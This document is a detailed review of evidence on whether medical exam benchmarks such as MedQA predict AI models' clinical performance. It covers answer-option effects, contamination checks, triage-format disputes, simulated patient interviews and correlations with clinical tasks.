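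- They shuffled the options, and in a harder version added wrong ones to make 26. Large models mostly kept their answers, with some losses at 26 options among those not trained to reason. Small models changed their answers much more often.
- They turned each question into a true-or-false judgment about a proposed answer, with and without the other options in view. Most large models could still confirm a right answer when they saw the other options. Without them, o1 and QwQ-32B became much less consistent.
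- They removed the correct answer. Every model often chose a wrong option even when "None of the above" was on the list. When the prompt merely told models to say so if no option was correct, most did so less than 40% of the time.

Wen and colleagues interpret the small models' trouble with shuffled options as a sign that the models had memorized answers, but a preference for certain letters or positions could produce the same result. They also expect people to do well on these tests, but they did not test any people.

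### Requiring a correct answer every time

Cocchieri and colleagues test whether a model answers the same question correctly in seven forms. Two are the standard multiple-choice question and a free-text version. The other five alter the multiple-choice version by removing the option letters, replacing them with Roman numerals, putting the correct answer in position D, asking for all the wrong options, or replacing the correct answer with "None of the provided options". The patient description is the same in all seven.

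The project's website, the University of Bologna's *ReMedQA* (2026), lists results for eleven models, including these:

| Model | MedQA, all seven correct | MedQA, all seven consistent | MedMCQA, all seven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65.9% | 68.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.4% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 50.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.0% | 37.9% | 23.6% |
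| MedGemma 4B | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

These scores are lower than the usual ones partly because a model must answer all seven versions of a question correctly to get credit. A model that was right 94% of the time on each version, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all seven right on only 65% of the questions (0.94⁷). GPT-5-mini's 65.9% could therefore come from a small error rate on every version or a large one on a single version. The "None of the provided options" version reduced consistency the most for every model.

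When GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to all seven versions of a MedQA question, it was right about 97% of the time (65.9 out of 68.2). A hospital could use this agreement as a sign that an answer is probably correct, though it would have to ask each question several times.

The website also reports that small models did better with free-text answers than with options, whereas every small model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study did much worse without options. The grading may explain the difference, because Cocchieri and colleagues matched each free-text answer to one of the original options. A vague answer could earn credit if it was closer to the correct option than to any of the others.

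### The Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues made four changes to questions from Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory exams:

1. Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" as options. The new version asks the model to name all the true statements.
2. Some have options such as "answers C and D are correct". The new version drops these and asks for every correct answer.
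3. In others, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the key.
4. Questions that can stand alone lose their options and become open-ended.

The changes cover 26,077 of 38,431 questions. Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models, none of them a flagship commercial system. For the questions in the first three groups, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original versions and 47.0% on the altered ones. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67.1% to 22.9%.

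The first two changes remove clues, but they also make the questions harder. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole set right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). On the original question, the same model could often recover from a mistake because its wrong combination would not be among the options. Blind guessing is right about 3% of the time with five statements, compared with 20% with five options. Human candidates would lose points for the same reasons.

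One small medical model, MediPhi, scored 3.8 points higher on the altered Polish questions. Lasik and colleagues traced this to its tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct", which earns points whenever that option is the right answer.

Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions. An AI model graded these answers. In the sample that experts checked, it accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220, so the models' scores in this study are probably too high.

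### Do newer models still have these problems?

Newer models still do worse without answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested several models released between April and July 2026, and the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 24 points.

The evidence on questions with the correct option missing is older. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and Wen and colleagues used models of about the same age. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-122B are more recent, but neither is its developer's strongest model. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell only slightly. This suggests that today's leading models, which also reason before answering, would do better than GPT-4o did, but none of these studies tested that.

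### Have the models seen the questions before?

Contamination could also raise multiple-choice scores, without any help from the options. Researchers have looked for it in training data and in models' behavior.

The direct way to check whether a model saw the test questions in training is to search its training text for them. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google's paper on Med-PaLM 2, counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in the training corpus. Only people with access to the corpus can run this search, and most developers keep their training text private.

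*MedLLM* (2026), a paper on a small open model, reports that the developers found no exact matches between the model's medical training text and MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. A search for shared runs of 20 words flagged 22 passages, about 0.0018% of the total, and all of them were ordinary biomedical phrases. These results rule out copied questions in this corpus, but they are little evidence about the much larger collections used to train commercial models. Searches for matching words also miss paraphrases.

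Other tests for memorized questions require access only to the model. Chen and colleagues hid one wrong option in each question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 succeeded on 5.6% of MedQA questions and Llama 3 on 3.1%. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 filled in 57% of the hidden options on MMLU, a general knowledge test. By comparison, the low MedQA figures are fairly reassuring evidence that those two models had not memorized the questions.

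Lasik and colleagues used a test that estimates what share of an exam was in a model's training data. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates were about 18% for the 2015 exams, 19% for 2020 and 14% to 18% for 2026. The model came out in 2024, so unless the 2026 exams reused old questions, most of the 2026 estimate must be false positives. In that case, the estimates for the older exams are probably too high as well.

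In Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, the best model rebuilt 27% of the questions from their options, and models that rebuilt more questions also tended to score higher. However, most of the reconstructions that raters checked could be made without remembering the question.

They also compared accuracy on the questions each model could and couldn't rebuild:

| | Questions rebuilt | Questions not rebuilt |
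|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% |

With options, the models scored 81.0% on the questions they couldn't rebuild, barely below the overall average of 82.3%. If their scores depended mainly on remembered questions, accuracy on these should have been far lower. The gap between the columns probably arises because easier questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not detectably more likely to answer it correctly.

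The large drop in scores without answer options is a reason to doubt that the models had memorized many answers, because a model that had memorized the wording of a correct answer could have reproduced it. The drop doesn't rule out contamination, though.

Models that can search the web may find a question and its answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this risk on 6,803 questions from several benchmarks, including MedQA. Kucharski recounts that after general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence's system in a 2026 comparison, the company objected that the other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers.

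### When the format makes a model look worse

The instructions around a question can also lower a score. An earlier test of the Polish exams included a sample answer in its prompt, and many models tended to copy it. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and, where possible, restricted replies to valid answers. Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 42.9% to 63.1%.

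A dispute in 2026 showed how much the format can matter for safety claims. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the triage advice, on how urgently someone needs care, given by ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions from the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that in 52% of emergencies the chatbot advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

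The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, much as in an exam: stay at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). It could not ask questions. The 52% came from 64 responses to four cases, each in 16 variations. Two cases described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned asthma.

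According to Kucharski, OpenAI replied that when it reran the test and let the model respond naturally, the model's responses included requests for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated independently in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

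In their first experiment, the researchers wrote their own cases and tested five models. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

An early version of their paper concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which six models answered the basic versions of the original study's 60 cases:

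| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models looked more dangerous when they answered in free text, but the answer scale explains much of the difference. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two AI graders had to convert this advice to a letter, and they often chose C because no letter stands for "today". Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was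 same-day advice of this kind. When the models had to pick a letter for the same case, they always chose D.

The answer key was also debatable. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers did not think the asthma patient without test results clearly needed the emergency department, and rated 20 of the answers as safe.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself or the 16 variations behind the 52%, so their results don't show that the product is safe. The models also generated new responses for each format, so they may sometimes have changed their advice as well as how they expressed it. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the basic version of one of the four emergency cases.

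## How does an exam case differ from a patient?

An exam case supplies the facts needed to answer one question. A doctor seeing a patient has to find those facts by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. When researchers make recent AI models gather the facts themselves, the models' scores fall by 12 to 37 percentage points. Most of the drop seems to come from questions the models fail to ask, although the largest study of this kind did not include the strongest models.

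### Chest pain on paper and in person

An invented exam item might present chest pain like this:

> A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of crushing chest pain that began 40 minutes ago and spreads to his left arm. He is sweating. He has high blood pressure and has smoked for 30 years. His blood pressure is 150/90 mm Hg in both arms. An ECG shows ST-segment elevation in leads II, III and aVF. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?

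The answer is a heart attack, and nearly every detail helps to identify it. For example, equal blood pressure in both arms makes a tear in the aorta less likely.

In a real emergency department, the same man might say that he has had indigestion since lunch and only came because his wife insisted. He might talk about a shoulder he strained in the garden and not mention his blood pressure until someone asks. The doctor has to find out whether the discomfort spreads, decide to order an ECG and read it. Early in a heart attack, the first ECG and the first blood test for heart damage can both look normal, so the doctor also has to decide whether to repeat them.

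The item writer has already done much of this work:

| Work | In the vignette | In the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the relevant facts | The text mentions the arm pain, sweating and smoking | The doctor has to ask about them or notice them |
| Leaving out noise | The strained shoulder doesn't appear | The patient talks about it at length |
| Interpreting findings | "ST-segment elevation" | A tracing on paper |
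| Fixing the moment of decision | One question, after the ECG | The doctor chooses when to act, wait or test again |
| Guaranteeing an answer | The diagnosis is among the options | The doctor may never find a cause |

A patient may leave out a detail that decides the case. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a model on simulated consultations. One simulated patient, a woman with swollen lips, thinks she has an allergy. If the model asks what medicines she takes, she says only "a blood pressure pill", and she gives its name only if the model asks for it. The name matters because some blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling, and an exam vignette would probably include it.

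### How much a vignette leaves out

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA's vignettes with doctors' progress notes from a large academic medical center. They used software to pick out terms from a standard medical vocabulary and found far more of them in the notes. They explain that item writers deliberately include only what a test-taker needs, whereas patient records contain many details irrelevant to the decision.

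They also sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of task, such as making a diagnosis, managing treatment and considering side effects. MedQA covers a range of these but has disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. A model's overall MedQA score is therefore a weaker guide to how well the model would manage a patient whose diagnosis is already known.

The number of medical terms measures how much a model has to read, which is only one part of what makes a case hard. Doctors write progress notes after they have questioned and examined the patient, so a model that reads even a long, messy note doesn't have to interview anyone. The comparison therefore captures only some of the difference between a vignette and a consultation.

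### Do models and doctors find the same facts relevant?

Exam-style cases contain some less relevant details. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees, most of them advanced, to answer questions from four collections, including MedBullets and MedXpertQA. The trainees then rated each sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. Of 1,404 questions with usable ratings, only 104 consisted entirely of highly relevant sentences. The less relevant sentences often covered allergies, travel, smoking or normal findings.

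Hao and colleagues compared these ratings with those of four models on the other 1,300 questions. They estimated how much each sentence had influenced the answers of three open-weight models, and asked the fourth model, GPT-4o, to rate the sentences itself. Agreement with the trainees ranged from 45% for Qwen-72B to 66% for Llama-70B. Models sometimes gave weight to an extreme but irrelevant laboratory value and overlooked subtler clues.

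Removing the sentences that trainees considered less relevant usually raised the models' scores. GPT-4o gained about 10 points on MedBullets and 25 on MedXpertQA, where it had started at only 16%. This suggests that irrelevant detail distracts models. But the ratings came only from trainees who had answered correctly, so removing the sentences they rated less relevant gives the model part of the solution, which could also explain the gains.

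The MedXpertQA result is also odd, because GPT-4o improved almost as much when the researchers kept the sentences most relevant to Qwen-72B, the model that agreed least with the trainees. The gain therefore can't depend much on the trainees' judgment. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that both ways of measuring a sentence's relevance to a model can be unreliable. All four models are also now old. The study is better evidence that models and trainees weigh a case differently than that the models weigh it badly.

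### Turning vignettes into conversations

The most direct way to measure the effect of the vignette is to make a model collect the same facts by talking to someone. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) did this in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, using 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. A language model plays the patient and answers in everyday words, based on the vignette. The model under test asks questions until it is confident, then gives a diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues later ran the test on a much newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 1,273 cases.

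| Form of the test | GPT-4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette, with options | 82.0% | 94.2% |
| Conversation, with options | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| Summary of the conversation, with options | 66.9% | 83.5% |
| Vignette, without options | 48.6% | 81.3% |
| Conversation, without options | 26.4% | 58.1% |

Gemini, the newer model, scored much higher than GPT-4 in every form of the test, but both models scored lower when they had to interview the patient instead of reading the case. With answer options, Gemini's score fell by 12 points and GPT-4's by 19. Without options, which is closer to what a doctor faces, the drops were nearly equal, at 23 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-4.

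Johri and colleagues suspected that models had trouble combining facts scattered over a long conversation, so they had each conversation rewritten as a single paragraph, using only what the patient had revealed. This recovered about 4 of GPT-4's 19 lost points and 1 of Gemini's 12. Most of the lost points must therefore depend on facts the patient never revealed.

GPT-4 obtained some of those facts by asking questions. It scored 52.0% when it had to choose an option from the patient's opening description alone. Asking questions raised its score to 62.7%, which closed about a third of the gap to its score on the full vignette.

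The models' instructions may partly explain their poor performance. The instructions told them to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but did not mention a physical examination or tests. If a diagnosis depended on a heart murmur or a blood count, a model that followed the instructions closely might never have received that information.

### Ordering tests as well as asking questions

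*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation by simulating encounters based on 1,000 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. In each of up to 50 turns, it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give its diagnosis. The patient answers only what the model asks. Test results, including any images, come from the published case, and tests the original doctors didn't do are reported as unavailable.

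Each model also diagnosed every case from a single prompt containing all the same information. In a third version, each model received the questions, test requests and replies from the encounters of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and only had to diagnose the case.

| Model | Whole case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
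| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

These figures include partly correct diagnoses, such as the right type of disease without the exact subtype. GLM's diagnosis was fully correct in only 37% of its own interviews.

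Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower when it had to gather the facts itself than when it was given the whole case. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from the whole case but only third best when it conducted the interview. When the models diagnosed from GLM's interviews instead, GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher than GLM, though the difference could be chance, and the three weakest models roughly doubled their scores. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the main problem is gathering evidence rather than interpreting it.

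The evidence for this is strong, but two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. A complete case file shows which tests the doctors thought worth doing, and Ravenda and colleagues note that some of these may themselves point to the diagnosis. For example, the choice to biopsy a particular organ is a clue even before the result is known. GLM's interviews contain similar hints, because its questions show the diagnoses it was checking for. They also include GLM's written descriptions of the images, so the weaker models received some interpretation along with the facts.

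*VeriDx* (2026) reports that leading models reason less well when a case unfolds in stages, even though each stage contains enough information for a sound judgment. This suggests that gathering facts is not the only difficulty.

### What do models fail to ask?

Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but GPT-6 Luna scored more than 20 points higher. For most models in Ravenda and colleagues' study, encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones, perhaps because harder cases take more turns.

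Models neglect physical examination. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the correct diagnosis and asked them to reconstruct the investigation behind it by requesting information, with up to 15 turns per case. Across 225 published cases, the models asked for tissue results in 74% to 86% of the cases that had them, but for examination findings in only 25% to 42%. Knowing the diagnosis may have made an examination seem unnecessary, and most of the models were small or fairly old. In a clinic, though, an examination is often the cheapest way to decide which test to order.

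Models can also stop gathering information too early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment, and the models had to request information one item at a time. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, so they often had not seen the genetic results that determine treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

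Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking for more would have helped, because a more capable model may be better at both asking and reasoning. *Hx2Dx* provides better evidence, since the models it tested improved when they received another model's interviews.

### How well can stronger models do?

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows that a model can do well in an interactive test based on 304 difficult cases from the same journal. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. The study also estimates what the tests would cost.

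| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's system, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has one model play five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The five-doctor version asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

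The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks. The 21 participants were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist. They could not use search engines or other outside resources, because the cases are online. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, although the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

o3's score of 78.6% in 2025 is not comparable with the top score of 54.4% in *Hx2Dx* in 2026, because the cases, graders and sources of information differ. Ravenda and colleagues also did not test larger reasoning models. Their simulated patient uses everyday language and volunteers nothing, while Microsoft's information source answers in clinical terms and its opening summary is longer. Microsoft's study also does not show how much having to ask for information lowered o3's score, because o3 never diagnosed the same cases from a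 complete file.

Practice on simulated cases seems to help. Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 of them, rewarding it for good questions and safe advice as well as for the right diagnosis. They had to penalize very long conversations, because otherwise the model worked through every possible symptom instead of focusing on likely diagnoses. In Johri and colleagues' free-text conversations, the model's score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. On vignettes with options it fell from 94.2% to 93.7%, so the exam format alone would have shown no improvement. Neither change was statistically significant. In a separate blinded comparison of 97 pairs of consultations, however, physicians thought the trained model gathered more complete information in 91% of cases.

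### The case for simplified cases

Exam writers have good reason to simplify cases. A vignette gives every test-taker the same facts, so a wrong answer is stronger evidence of weak knowledge or reasoning. If a model instead interviews a patient and gets the diagnosis wrong, the cause could also be poor questions from the model or unhelpful answers from the patient.

Simulated patients make scores harder to compare, because a score can depend on which model plays the patient. *AgentClinic* (2024), an earlier interactive test based partly on MedQA, reports diagnostic accuracy of 52% when GPT-4 played the patient and 46% when Mixtral did, probably because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers.

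*Hx2Dx* itself uses complete cases to measure how well models interpret evidence. GPT-6 Luna was the best of the tested models at this, but the interview scores alone would not have shown it, because two other models scored higher. A benchmark that presents each case both in full and as an interview can show whether a model needs more medical knowledge or needs to ask better questions.

This defense works only if people interpret vignette scores as measures of how well a model uses facts that someone else has gathered. That may be close to what matters for a tool that helps a doctor think through a case the doctor has already investigated. But gathering facts is a large part of the job for a chatbot that questions patients before they see anyone, and the score doesn't measure it. *AgentClinic* found that a model's MedQA score only weakly predicted how well it did when it had to obtain the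 facts itself.

Interactive tests also simplify clinical practice. Alaa and colleagues point out that a simulation is itself a constructed test whose validity needs checking. Ravenda and colleagues left out patients who could not speak for themselves, such as those in a coma. Every patient in their test has a known diagnosis, usually an uncommon one or a common one with unusual features. Microsoft's test likewise has no patients who are healthy or have a minor illness, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A model that suggested a rare disease for every patient could do well on these cases and still cause many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

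## Do exam scores predict how well AI performs in clinical work?

Models that score much higher on exams usually do better on clinical tasks too, but the scores are a poor guide to which of the leading models would do best in a clinic. Most of the evidence comes from older models, and much of it measures "clinical" performance with more test questions. Studies of live patient care are more realistic, but a study of a single AI tool can't show whether a model with a higher exam score would have helped patients more.

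### How to test the prediction

The most direct way to test an exam's criterion validity is to rank several models by exam score and by performance in clinical work, then compare the two rankings. Similar rankings are evidence that the exam predicts clinical performance. The result may vary by task, since an exam could predict diagnostic performance well but the quality of discharge letters poorly.

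When models all score near the top of an exam (the ceiling effect), luck accounts for more of the differences between their scores, so a weak correlation with clinical performance is hard to interpret. If luck and ability contribute equally to the variance in exam scores, those scores would correlate with clinical skill at only about 0.71 (√0.5), even if exam ability and clinical skill were perfectly correlated.

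In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to score 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The physicians who rechecked MedQA had unanimously rejected about 37 of the answers it marks as correct. Unless OpenEvidence used a corrected version, Darwin gave those rejected answers too.

Researchers can also test the prediction one question at a time, by checking whether a model is more likely to be right about real patients with a disease if it correctly answers an exam question about that disease.

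### Matching exam questions to patient records

Alaa and colleagues tried this with seven models. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten progress notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan mentioned it. They then measured how often a model made the right decision on those records after answering the exam question correctly:

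α = probability of being right on a matched record, given a right answer on MedQA

α was 0.56 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for GPT-4. Alaa and colleagues concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients, because α was little higher than each model's accuracy on all the records.

That comparison makes the exam look less useful than it was. If a model answers most exam questions correctly, most of the records belong to those questions, so α can't be far from its overall accuracy. It is more informative to compare α with β, the model's accuracy on records whose exam question it missed. Assuming that the overall accuracy covers the records for every question, β follows from the published figures:

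accuracy on all records = α × MedQA accuracy + β × (1 − MedQA accuracy)

For Llama 3, 0.48 = 0.56 × 0.54 + β × 0.46, so β is about 0.39.

| Model | MedQA | All records | Records, question right (α) | Records, question missed (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
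| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift β by a few points. Even so, four of the seven models were at least twice as likely to be right about a patient when they had answered the matching exam question correctly. This may be partly because well-known diseases are easier in both exams and records.

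The exam was much worse at ranking the models. The rank correlation between the MedQA and record columns is about zero whether or not GPT-4 is included, but seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The experiment has other weaknesses, some of which Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. They matched records by the answer alone, so a question about aspirin for a child with Kawasaki disease could be paired with notes on adults who take aspirin after a heart attack. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records, and if those cases counted as wrong, its 28% score partly reflects refusals. The models also had answer options on MedQA but not on the records. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the newer models scored 31 points lower on average without the options, so this difference could explain much of GPT-4's 43-point drop.

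All seven models are now old. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and a hospital could repeat it with current models and closer matches.

### Pooling 168 studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies that each compared at least three models on a clinical task. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results on the task. They then averaged these correlations, giving somewhat more weight to tasks with more test cases.

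The average for MedQA was 0.59, the highest of any benchmark they examined. For comparison, MedQA's correlation with other medical benchmarks averaged 0.81. The link with clinical results was weaker for some kinds of work than for others:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
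| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from clinical texts | 13 | 0.28 |

The correlation was 0.76 when the clinical task used board exam questions and 0.54 when it used case vignettes. For general internal medicine it was only 0.38.

MedQA scores therefore predict performance best on tasks that resemble an exam, and most of the tasks tested were of that kind. Vignettes, quizzes and board exams supplied 78% of the results, and two-thirds of the evaluations were multiple choice. Kim and Yoon call all of this "real-world clinical performance", but only 12% of the results came from sources other than vignettes, quizzes, exams and frequently asked questions.

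MedQA may predict clinical results largely because it measures general ability rather than medical knowledge. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and scores on two non-medical tests also correlated with the clinical results, at 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test.

Pooling so many studies has its own problems. The average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the 0.59 is an average of coarse numbers. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. When a study didn't say which version of a commercial model it had used, they assumed it was the latest one available at the time.

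More than half the results were for GPT models, and the literature search ended in January 2025, before most reasoning models appeared. Many of the studies probably compared a strong model with a clearly weaker one, such as GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and almost any test would rank them correctly. MedQA would probably rank today's leading models less accurately.

### MedHELM's rankings

MedHELM offers a cleaner comparison, because the same nine models took every test. Its developers worked with 29 clinicians on a list of 121 jobs that health care staff do, sorted into five categories, and found or built benchmarks to cover them. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports these ranges of average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

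| Category | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The developers conclude that models are better at writing notes and explaining things to patients than at administration. That may be true, but the categories are scored differently. A jury of three AI models grades most of the written work, and some of its marks are generous, averaging above 4.7 out of 5 for clarity. Administrative tasks more often have a single right answer.

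Results on individual tasks are more informative. The models did badly at calculating medical values from patient notes, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. Even the best model scored only about a third of the marks on each task.

MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins across the 37 benchmarks. Here are the win rates beside the same models' MedQA scores:

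| Model | MedQA | MedHELM win rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 23% |

The rank correlation is high, at about 0.81, although it is raised slightly because MedQA and three other exam sets count toward the win rate. The MEDIRT study found similarly good agreement between exam accuracy and MedHELM results for six models.

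The three weakest models scored lowest on MedQA, but the exam was much less useful for comparing the stronger ones. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by only one point on MedQA but by 23 points in win rate. A hospital choosing between them by exam score would have had little reason to prefer the one that did much better on the other tasks.

### General models against clinical tools

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared general-purpose models with AI tools sold to doctors. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on MedQA, HealthBench and real questions from doctors.

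The researchers added the real questions in response to peer review. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the models might have trained on both public benchmarks. The reviewer also pointed out that an OpenAI model was grading answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, and that another OpenAI model was among those being tested. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools by hand but used programming interfaces for the general models, and the two methods can produce different answers.

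Vishwanath and colleagues switched to three graders from different companies and added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal chatbot. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them:

| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
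| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians rated the general models above the clinical tools. This is some evidence that exam scores predict performance in clinical work, since the general models had also scored higher on the exam. The ratings did not clearly separate the systems within either group, and no system produced significantly more harmful content or invented facts than the others.

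Critics dispute how much the ratings mean. In the blog post *what did they actually measure?*, galsapir (2026) notes that the main statistical tests used only the 74 questions that all six systems answered. The systems differed most in clarity and least in correctness. The study didn't assess citations, a main reason to use a reference tool, and outsiders can't check the full set of questions because it is private.

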